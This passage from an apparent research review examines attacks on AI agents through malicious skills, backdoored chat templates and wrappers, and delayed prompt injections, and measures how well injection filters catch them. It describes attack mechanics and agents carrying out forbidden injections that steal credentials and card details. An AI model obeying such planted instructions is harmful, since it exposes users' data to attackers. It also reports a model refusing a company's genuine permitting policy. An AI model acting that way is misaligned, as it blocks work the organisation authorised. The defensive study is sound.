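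The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads API keys or downloads and runs a script. Fixed patterns miss too much in written instructions, so for those they added an auto-rater, a general model that judged whether the text tried to override the user or hide something. This left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials planted in it and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 did something alarming. Two of the researchers separately compared what each of those skills claimed to do with what it did, and counted a skill as malicious only if both were reasonably confident. They agreed on 94.5% of the cases and settled the rest after looking at more evidence.

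The researchers identified 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal behaviour looks suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. One was disguised as a calculator and gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. Another handled email and sent a blind copy of each message to the attacker, as postmark-mcp did.

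How many of these attacks worked through prompts depends on what one counts. Across the 157 skills, the researchers recorded 632 malicious or dangerous elements, 84.2% of them in the skills' instruction files and 8.5% in program code. But an instruction file can include commands that download a script, and these were the most common element. Only a third of the elements were attempts to manipulate the agent or misuse what it knew. 110 of the skills relied on running outside code, usually to steal credentials, and contained no attempt to override the agent's instructions. Only 24 skills contained an explicit override, and 8 of those also used outside code.

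*MalSkillBench* (2026) reaches a similar view from 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, another public registry. It classes most of them as ordinary supply-chain attacks adapted to a new format. The format does help the attacker, because the instructions can present the theft as part of the user's task, for example by describing password collection as setting up a login. A few skills went further, including one that installed a hook in the agent itself, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again.

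The true number of malicious skills in the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied is probably higher than 157. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and the runs they did lasted at most 60 seconds each, so a skill that waited for a certain date or a second session would have gone undetected. They reread a tenth of the rejected candidates and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, a rate that would add roughly 80 overall. They also report that 93.2% of that sample contained dormant triggers that never fired during the test. If most of those triggers were malicious, the count would be too low by thousands, but the paper does not establish that they were, and ordinary programs also contain conditions that wait for some event.

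Later audits used other methods and also confirmed few malicious skills relative to the size of the registries. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400, or 0.27% of all the skills covered. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills. Reviewers checked a sample of those flagged and found 82 that hid an attack inside something useful. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but the team did not have time to review everything its detectors flagged.

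*SkillProbe* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 31,132 skills that found a vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, and most come from careless authors. The figure is more than a hundred times the rate of confirmed malice, so quoting it as the share of malicious skills is badly wrong.

These attacks are real in that people uploaded the skills to harm users, but the audits count uploads, and a skill harms no one unless someone installs it. The skills are also the only case here in which attacks clearly had to get past a filter. According to *SkillProbe*, ClawHub checks each skill after publication by matching it against known malware and analysing its code with a language model. These checks detect known malicious payloads, explicit prompt injections, and passwords or keys written into the skill's own files. Three of the registries in the *MalSkills*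 audit claimed to have some kind of security check, and 262 of the 400 confirmed skills came from those three. Such checks evidently let some attacks through, but the number they stopped is unknown because an auditor who downloads a registry sees only the skills that remain in it.

### Chat templates and wrappers

The last route is the chat template, which formats the prompt for the model. A company that doesn't want to send its data to a model provider can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on its own machines. The download usually includes the chat template. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is a small program that runs before every reply. Volunteers make many of these compressed copies, so the file often comes from someone other than the model's developer.

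Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what such a volunteer could do by adding fewer than ten lines to the template, without changing the model's parameters. The altered template checked the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase was there, the template inserted a hidden instruction as a system message at the start of the sequence, before the company's own rules. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

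The team tested this on eighteen models from seven families, using 500 factual questions for each combination of template (clean or altered) and phrase (present or absent). On average, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly with the clean template and no phrase, but only 15% with the altered template and the phrase. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In a separate test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a link chosen by the attacker, and they did so about 90% of the time when the link was in plain view.

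Agents were also vulnerable, but less uniformly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while an attacker tries to divert them, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of runs with a small Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with a small Qwen model. The researchers attribute the low Qwen figure to the model running out of room to reason or focusing on the user's task, not to it treating the instruction as suspicious. They also altered the models behind two popular open-source agents. In all four triggered trials, the shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. The coding agent added a hostile script to the website it was building.

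An input filter typically examines the user's message or a document the model is about to read. In this attack both are clean, because the template adds the malicious instruction after the filter has run, when it assembles the final sequence. A check of the complete sequence just before the model receives it would cover the instruction, and a comparison with the original developer's template would reveal the added lines without any judgement about language. Few companies have reason to do either if they think of the template as formatting. The altered files passed the automated security scans at Hugging Face, which hosts about 1.8 million files in this format.

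Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the attack bypassed every injection defence they tested in the benchmarks. One defence, an added warning to the model, cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks, making it unusable in practice. A defence that uses markers to label outside data had no measurable effect, as expected, because the injected instruction isn't in that data. They demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, on models of at most 72 billion parameters. It does not apply to companies that use a model through its developer's own service, where the developer controls the template.

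*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrates an attack that changes a model's answer before the user sees it. The attack altered the wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompt and tidies up the answer, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. Each looked harmless alone, but when the two matched, the wrapper changed the answer. This worked in fifteen deployments without any change to the models. A filter on the prompt can't stop this attack, because the change comes after the model has replied. The attack also needed a secret key that someone had to supply on the machine running the wrapper, which makes it less alarming, since an attacker who can arrange that may have easier options.

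### How common are such attacks?

These cases are weak evidence of how often third-party prompts cause harm. Researchers looking for new kinds of weakness discovered or built most of them, so the number of cases depends as much on what researchers choose to study as on how many attackers there are. The mail server and the skills involved real attackers, but they relied mainly on code. None of the cases involves a criminal planting an instruction in an MCP prompt template for a customer to run.

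Only the skill audits provide a rate, and a single large campaign can change it substantially. One actor, who mass-produced skills that imitated well-known brands, accounts for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Without that actor, the rate would fall from 0.16% to about 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* likewise reports that its 703 skills came largely from a few big campaigns.

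Auditing MCP prompt templates in the same way would be much harder. A registry of skills holds complete files that anyone can download and search, but an MCP server could send an auditor a clean template and send other users a malicious one. If a company's assistant followed a planted instruction, the company might see only a normal tool call in its logs. The absence of reported attacks through templates could therefore mean that they are very rare or that nobody has looked for them.

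## How do prompt-injection filters work, and how much do they catch?

A company that wants to keep using its vendor's templates can place a filter between the vendor's text and the model. The simplest filters use rules. A developer writes patterns, such as the word "ignore" shortly before "instructions", and the filter blocks any text that matches one. Rules run quickly and anyone can inspect them, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing different words. Munirathinam, who develops an open-source filter, tested its rules on 8,276 attack prompts from three published collections (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026). The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler ones hidden in data. The vendor's line about audit copies would probably get through too, since every word in it could appear in an ordinary business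 instruction.

Classifiers and auto-raters depend less on exact wording. They also need more explanation, because how they reach a verdict affects which texts they miss.

### From text to score

The sales assistant's application could send the vendor's text to a classifier before the model receives it. Software would first split the text into tokens, as it would for any language model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers that accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and 512 tokens is roughly a page of English. Some classifiers split a longer text into pieces, score each piece, and keep the highest score. Most drop everything past their limit, so one with a 512-token limit would never receive a harmful line on the second page.

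The tokens then pass through a neural network, usually far smaller than the agent's own model. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts each list to take account of the surrounding tokens. A final step reduces all this to two totals, *a* for "injection" and *b* for "harmless", and converts them to a score:

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 if the totals are equal and about 0.95 if *a* exceeds *b* by 3. The application blocks the text if the score is above a threshold, typically 0.5.

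The network learns what to look for from examples rather than written rules. Its developers collect texts that people or other programs have labelled as injections or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its scores match the labels. A high score therefore means that a text resembles the injections in the training data more than the harmless examples. A score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of texts with that score are malicious, because that share also depends on how common malicious texts are in the company's traffic.

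An auto-rater needs no special training. Liu used two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave each a system message telling it to answer "Yes" if the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Otherwise it was to answer "No", including when the text only described a procedure or contained ordinary requests between people. A second message contained the user's request, the tool's name and the text the tool had returned. Liu then divided the model's probability of "Yes" as its first word by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This gives a score between 0 and 1, so an auto-rater can have a threshold too.

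An auto-rater's main advantage is that it can take the user's request into account. An instruction to send an email is expected if the user asked for an email, but suspicious if the user asked for a summary. Most classifiers receive only the text being checked. One of the fifteen, Sheltron, has an undocumented way to accept the user's request, but when Liu used it, the share of harmless τ-bench outputs that Sheltron flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

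### Where the filter goes

A company can run either kind of filter at several points, and each point exposes different text to it.

The filter can check a skill's files or a server's tool descriptions at installation. Nobody is waiting for an answer then, so the company can use a slow model and a human reviewer. But with an MCP template, the company can check only samples, and the vendor can change the text the next day.

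Checking the template when it loads avoids that problem, because the filter examines exactly what the model is about to receive. The check adds a short delay to every run.

A filter can also check tool output before it enters the agent's context, as in Liu's setup. When the filter flags something, the application either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person, so a false alarm keeps the user's task from being completed. A filter placed here doesn't check the vendor's template, which arrives as a user message. A company could buy a good filter, connect it to its tools as the instructions recommend, and never run it on a third-party prompt.

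The last point at which a filter can run is just before an action, when it compares the tool call the model proposes, such as an email with its recipients, with the user's request. It could catch an unfamiliar address no matter how the template phrased the instruction, but not an address that a server adds after the call, as postmark-mcp did.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

Two numbers describe a filter's performance on a set of labelled texts. The detection rate is the share of malicious texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold flags more attacks but also more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

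PIGuard, a classifier from academic researchers, caught 73.1% of injections in tool outputs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. That was at its default threshold, where it also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until only 1% of the harmless outputs exceeded it, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. Many harmless outputs scored as high as the malicious ones, so no threshold could separate them.

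This second measure is the share of malicious texts a filter catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake. It is more useful for agents than the default figures because agents process far more harmless text than malicious text. Liu's figures slightly overstate how well the filters would work in practice, because the threshold was chosen using the same harmless texts that appeared in the test, whereas a company would have to choose its threshold in advance.

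### Fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks

A fair test needs tool outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results. All 339 outputs were clean because nobody had planted an attack. Liu then planted attacks in the same simulated mailboxes, calendars and bank accounts, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. An earlier attempt had searched for the attack's exact wording, but AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats an output, so one entire type of attack was labelled harmless.

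Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu inserted some from InjecAgent into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table shows results, in percent, for eight of the fifteen classifiers and both auto-raters. The columns for harmless outputs use each filter's default threshold, and the other three show detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

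| Filter | Harmless flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless flagged, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
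| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Auto-rater (Qwen) | not reported | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Auto-rater (Llama) | not reported | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

On AgentDojo, nine of the fifteen classifiers caught fewer than 30% of the injections and the other six caught more than 60%. A company that chose by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which scored 95.1% there but ranked thirteenth on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks' rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was only 0.28 even between the two agent benchmarks, which could be chance with fifteen classifiers.

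False alarms were more consistent, in that a classifier that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to flag many on the other (correlation 0.67). JasperLS flagged most harmless outputs on both and would have stopped at least 98% of tasks in which nothing was wrong. PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of such tasks on AgentDojo. One of its false alarms was on a two-word confirmation that a password had been updated, which it scored 1.00.

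ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, so a trial on ordinary documents would not have revealed the high rate on tool outputs. Much of the difference seems to come from format, since tool outputs are full of field names and punctuation that seldom appear in prose. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it still detected only 3.0% of injections.

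The auto-raters caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers caught, even though the auto-raters are many times larger. Llama's AgentDojo result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few harmless outputs had high scores and made the 1% threshold unstable. Liu tried only one set of criteria, so a better-written question might improve the results.

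These results come from simulations with published attacks. Liu calls the detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who adapts to a particular filter would lower them. The comparison also leaves out the commercial filters that companies rent, which their makers don't release for this kind of test.

### Why the rankings change

Two of the developers published enough about their training data for Liu to examine it. PIGuard's data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. Liu tested PIGuard only on attacks from the half of BIPIA set aside for testing, none of which appeared in the training data. But both halves came from the same generator, and the attacks were in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's 95.1% is therefore a valid result for material similar to its training data, but a poor guide to its performance on other material.

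PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts rather than as part of a tool's output. This let Liu test whether PIGuard had learned to recognise an attack's wording in new surroundings. If it had, it should have done better on τ-bench with those 53 attacks than with the other nine. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing the 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the nine. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

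By contrast, Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant datasets used to train the Horizon-Labs classifier, although the search could detect only exact copies, not paraphrases. Those datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, so the classifier had trained on texts of the right form. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks.

The same explanation probably applies to Prismor, whose developers trained it on two collections of prompts. AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly, much as a hostile user would, and Prismor caught 72.2% of them. On τ-bench, where the attacks were inside product names, it caught 15.2%.

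Some filters also missed most attacks of particular kinds. Some of BIPIA's injections are instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best filter caught 39%, and every other one caught at most 20%. The Qwen auto-rater caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's question, such as by reversing the text. Its criteria covered actions and tasks, so an altered answer may not have met them.

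### False alarms on harmless prompts

The harmless texts in Liu's agent tests were mostly records and confirmations. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They trained three classifiers and tested them alongside four existing filters. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are real), and a perfect filter scores 1.

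They then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen because they mentioned topics such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. The classifier blocked 31.4% of them. It also blocked 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to look as much like attacks as possible. Both sets were stress tests, and it flagged only about 1.2% of ordinary harmless text. A company whose staff discuss security all day would see a rate closer to the stress-test results than a furniture retailer would.

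Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every setting and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking no more than 10% of the 872 prompts. In one training run, 32.1% of all the attack-like harmless prompts scored at least 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would still block them.

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples that used security language and retrained the classifier. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, which the added examples resembled much less. As with PIGuard, the classifier improved only on texts like those in its training data. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples closer to the public prompts would have fixed the remaining false alarms.

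### Injections that wait for a trigger

An unfamiliar form can also hide an attack. An ordinary injection might tell the agent to forward all the user's emails. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) rewrote such instructions to apply only later, for example when the user says "thanks". Across seven models, the delayed version led to the harmful tool call in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% for the direct version. Grok-4.20 never made the harmful call with the direct version, but did so in 34.2% of cases with the delayed one.

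One test ran three released filters on 1,870 documents with delayed instructions and 3,998 harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the documents with delayed instructions, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 16.5%.

The ranking changed again on live agent traffic. PIShield, which examines the internal activity of a separate language model while that model processes the text, had been the weakest on documents. But here it flagged 56.6% of malicious tool outputs, compared with 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2 and 1.2% for PIGuard. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the released filters caught at most 18.8% of malicious tool outputs, which is consistent with the figures for the other two but not for PIShield.) Delayed attacks succeeded in 34.3% of episodes without a filter, 31.7% with PIGuard and 9.7%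 with PIShield.

Szczepaniak and colleagues then retrained the filters on delayed instructions. Detection on documents rose to between 88% and 99%, and the attack success rate on agent traffic fell to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with PIGuard. PIShield improved to 99.2% on documents but got much worse on agent traffic, where 29.2% of attacks now succeeded. The researchers attribute the decline to having retrained PIShield on texts of up to 256 tokens and then applied it to much longer ones.

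Retraining evidently works against an attack the defender already has examples of. The training and test instructions came from the same generator, which assembled them from a fixed stock of sentence patterns, triggers and goals. The researchers say the gains are strictly limited to that kind of data. Their own filter, DeFuse, caught 88.0% of delayed instructions built from parts it had not trained on, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. A company would still need someone to notice each new form of attack and collect examples of it.

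### Several filters in a row

Defences can also combine methods so that one catches what another misses. CASCADE, a defence of this type for MCP, applies rules, compares the text with 565 reference examples, and can use a local language model to review doubtful cases. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, who built CASCADE, audited its decisions on 5,000 texts one by one in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

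Without the language model, CASCADE caught 94.8% of the malicious texts and had a false-positive rate of 11.7%, if referrals count as flags. If only blocks count, it caught 0.8% and had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The 94.8% detection rate and the 1.5% false-positive rate therefore use different definitions of a flag. CASCADE blocked 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total. About 70% of the test texts were malicious, so it would refer a smaller share in normal use, but it also referred about one in ten harmless texts.

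The language model reviewed 32.6% of the texts, taking about 2.5 seconds per text. It blocked 1,492 referred texts, 1,443 of them correctly. It found no malicious texts that the earlier stages had allowed.

The audit also found behaviour that the system's description did not mention. A component meant to check the model's replies for leaked passwords was mistakenly checking the start of each input. It blocked all 23 of the harmless texts that CASCADE stopped without using the language model, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The thresholds were also different for about the first 50 requests, so CASCADE blocked some texts early in the run but only referred identical ones later.

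The test data also inflated the results. Nearly two thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone showed whether a record was malicious. Putting the same texts in wrappers raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0% and cut false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%. The developers had also used these records, at least in part, to set the thresholds. They deserve credit for reporting these problems, since few vendors publish enough for an outsider to find similar ones.

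### What a 1% false-positive rate means in daily use

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter checks a million texts for a company's agents, and one in a thousand is malicious. This rate is assumed, since nobody has measured it for third-party prompts. If the filter performs as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, with 82.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, it will catch about 822 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless texts.

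| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 822 | 178 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,812 | 989,188 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,812 alarms, 822 are real, or about 7.6%. A reviewer will dismiss roughly twelve harmless texts for every attack and will never see the 178 attacks the filter missed. Shire and Kim similarly calculated that, with 999 harmless texts for every injection, 7.0% of their best classifier's alarms would be real, despite its F1 score of 0.988. If attacks made up one text in a hundred instead, about 45% of the alarms in the example would be real.

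If one text in a thousand is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. Horizon-Labs may be that good on some traffic, since at its default threshold it flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. But a filter that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless texts would also have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 339. A company would need to see no false alarms in about 3,600 harmless outputs to be equally confident that the rate is about 0.08% or lower.

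False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads twenty tool outputs and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, the chance that it stops the task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice the checks are not independent. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent checks would have stopped about 70% of tasks, but PIGuard stopped 59.8%, partly because its false alarms were concentrated in certain tasks. People who do those tasks are likely to be stopped repeatedly, because a filter that flags a routine confirmation message will probably flag it every time.

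The same arithmetic applies inside a long document if the filter splits it into pieces and flags the whole document when any piece exceeds the threshold. Szczepaniak and colleagues give the formula for *N* independent pieces with a false-positive rate of *p* each:

false-positive rate for the document = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Their filter divides a 2,000-word document with an inserted instruction into 402 overlapping pieces. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of being flagged, the formula gives a 98% chance that the filter flags a harmless document of that size. In their test, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the filter flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts and every harmless 2,000-word text. To flag only 1% of harmless documents that long, the filter would need a threshold that flags only about one harmless piece in 40,000.

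### Data that contains instructions, and prompts that consist of them

The tests by Liu and by Szczepaniak and colleagues check whether a piece of data contains an instruction. A command to an AI assistant is out of place in a calendar entry or a product name, so a filter can catch many injections just by detecting such commands. Liu's criteria for the auto-raters describe tool data as "supposed to be passive information".

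A filter that looks for instructions would find them in every prompt template, safe or malicious, so its detection rate of 82.2% or 100% on tool output doesn't measure how well it would tell the two apart. Comparing with the user's request, as the auto-rater does, also helps less here, because the salesperson's request is little more than the template.

Of these studies, Shire and Kim's comes closest to testing templates, because its harmless examples include prompts that people had written for a model. They marked the public prompts that contained certain types of explicit instruction, such as telling the model to act as somebody or to run a script. Their best classifier blocked 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. Templates often begin by giving the model a role. A sales template that says nothing about security might well be blocked less often than these prompts were, but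 none of these studies tested a filter on pairs of working templates in which only one had been altered to serve its author.

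## Can a filter tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one?

Every prompt template consists of instructions, so a useful filter has to decide whether each one serves the user and the organisation. Whether it does can depend on facts that are not in the template.

The vendor's line about audit copies is an example. If the company's contract says that the vendor will keep an independent record of every summary, perhaps because a regulator wants one, the line does what the company is paying for, and blocking it interferes with the service. If the contract doesn't mention copies, the same line sends confidential customer data to an outsider without permission. The words, the address and the resulting tool call are identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the template must treat them alike and get one wrong. A more capable model would do no better without access to the contract.

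Many defences against prompt injection assume that instructions and data occupy separate parts of the input. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences do not apply to skills, where a filter must judge whether any of the instructions are malicious. A test of one such defence, Attention Tracker, supports their argument. It examines attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier token as it processes text, and relies on injected instructions drawing attention away from the user's. According to *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, it scored 0.564 on skills that people had already classified. The score is the chance that the filter rates a random malicious skill above a random harmless one, so 0.5 would be guessing. A model reading a skill is supposed to attend to its instructions throughout, so malicious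 ones cause little of the shift in attention that the filter relies on.

### The same instruction, permitted and forbidden

Schmotz and colleagues, whose team includes the researchers behind the October 2025 backup-script demonstration, built Skill-Inject, a benchmark in which the same instruction can be right or wrong. It uses 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. The researchers wrote 30 obvious injections, which an agent should never carry out. In one, the seventh item in a list of working principles for Python programmers, the agent is told to put the user's documents in encrypted archives, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals. The stated reason is data security.

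The other 41 injections depend on context. One tells the agent to back up each edited presentation to "our central server" and gives the address. The researchers paired the injections with realistic tasks to make 202 pairs, 76 with obvious injections and 126 with context-dependent ones. They ran the tasks in isolated containers with three commercial coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. An auto-rater then checked the output and command history to determine whether the agent had carried out the injection and whether it had finished the user's task.

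The researchers tested each context-dependent injection under three conditions: no security policy, a short policy that permitted the action, and a short policy that prohibited it. They put the policies at the highest level of authority the agent offered and kept the skill the same throughout. The table shows the percentage of context-dependent injections that each model carried out.

| Model | No policy | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted minus forbidden |
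|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 68.3 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | −5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7 | 57.6 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
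| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 | 25.9 |

(The paper's main text gives a range of 41% to 79% without a policy, which does not match these detailed results.)

An agent that applied the policy perfectly would carry out every permitted instruction and no forbidden one, a difference of 100 percentage points. The largest difference in the tests was 29.5 points. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out instructions less often when they were forbidden, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the forbidden ones. The tests date from February 2026 and do not cover newer models, some of which resisted attacks in tool descriptions much better.

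Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake, carrying out only 1.4% of the instructions that the policy permitted. In one run it described the policy as malicious text made to look authoritative. The researchers tried other wordings, but none reliably changed this. The suspicion had some basis, since attackers do forge permissions and the policy ended with an order in capitals to comply. But if a model rejects a company's genuine policy, the company cannot use that policy to tell the model which instructions are allowed.

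The results for forbidden actions may slightly overstate the failure. In the backup example, the policy that permits the transfer gives the server's exact address, while the one that forbids it only bans transfers to "unapproved destinations", so the agent had to infer that the address was not approved. Companies write real policies in much the same way, and such policies are hard to apply without a list of approved destinations.

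Agents also carried out obvious injections, which would be illegitimate under any contract, so missing context cannot explain these results. The rates ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect a general difficulty completing tasks, since without a policy it finished 64.8% of users' tasks in the context-dependent tests, the lowest share in the table.

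An attacker can also supply context. Schmotz and colleagues added a supporting sentence to the skill's description, which the agent receives before the user's task. This raised the average rate for forbidden actions across three models from 26.1% to 43.7%. A filter that judges a skill partly by its author's description may have the same weakness.

### What auto-raters catch

Schmotz and colleagues also tested seven models as dedicated filters, rather than as agents in the middle of a task. They gave each model the skill files and asked only whether it would recommend the skill, yes or no. The models recommended between 88.2% and 98.5% of the clean skills. When the files contained an injection, the share fell to between 4.4% (Opus 4.5) and 35.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). Most of the models did well. The test is close to one with paired templates, since the models assessed the same working text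 with and without an alteration.

The models did worse when a policy permitted the added instruction, so that recommending the skill was correct. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of these skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 4.4%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended 10.3% without a policy and 63.2% with one, so some models can use organisational context. An auto-rater that rejects every unexplained upload will score well on a test where all the uploads are attacks, but in a company that has arranged for some uploads, it would also block legitimate ones, such as audit copies required by contract.

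*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports an even better result for its auto-rater, which flagged all 78 malicious skills in a labelled set of 100 and none of the 22 harmless ones. The best fixed-analysis tool missed 15% of the malicious skills. In categories such as prompt injection and memory poisoning (planting text that the agent will rely on in later sessions), conventional tools missed 89% to 100%. CodeBERT, a model for analysing code, caught none of nine memory-poisoning skills.

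The gap between the two methods is plausible, because these attacks are written in sentences and the conventional tools mainly scan for suspicious code. The perfect score is less convincing. When the researchers tested four models as the auto-rater, detection ranged from 35% to 95%, so a company can't count on 100% from whichever model it uses. The harmless set is also very small, at 22 skills. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless skill in ten would still have about a one-in-ten chance of flagging none of them.

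### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

A filter can get some of the missing context from the skill's own description. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, define 29 capabilities that a skill might have, such as reading files, sending data over a network or using credentials. Their system extracts one set of capabilities, *D*, from what the skill declares about itself, and another, *A*, from its code and instructions. It then computes two differences:

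undeclared capabilities = *A* \ *D* (in *A* but not in *D*)

unused declarations = *D* \ *A* (in *D* but not in *A*)

A calculator skill that reads passwords, for example, has an undeclared capability. An auto-rater receives evidence of such capabilities together with the skill's files and classifies the skill as malicious or safe. A fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict when the evidence is strong enough, for example when the code downloads a program and runs it.

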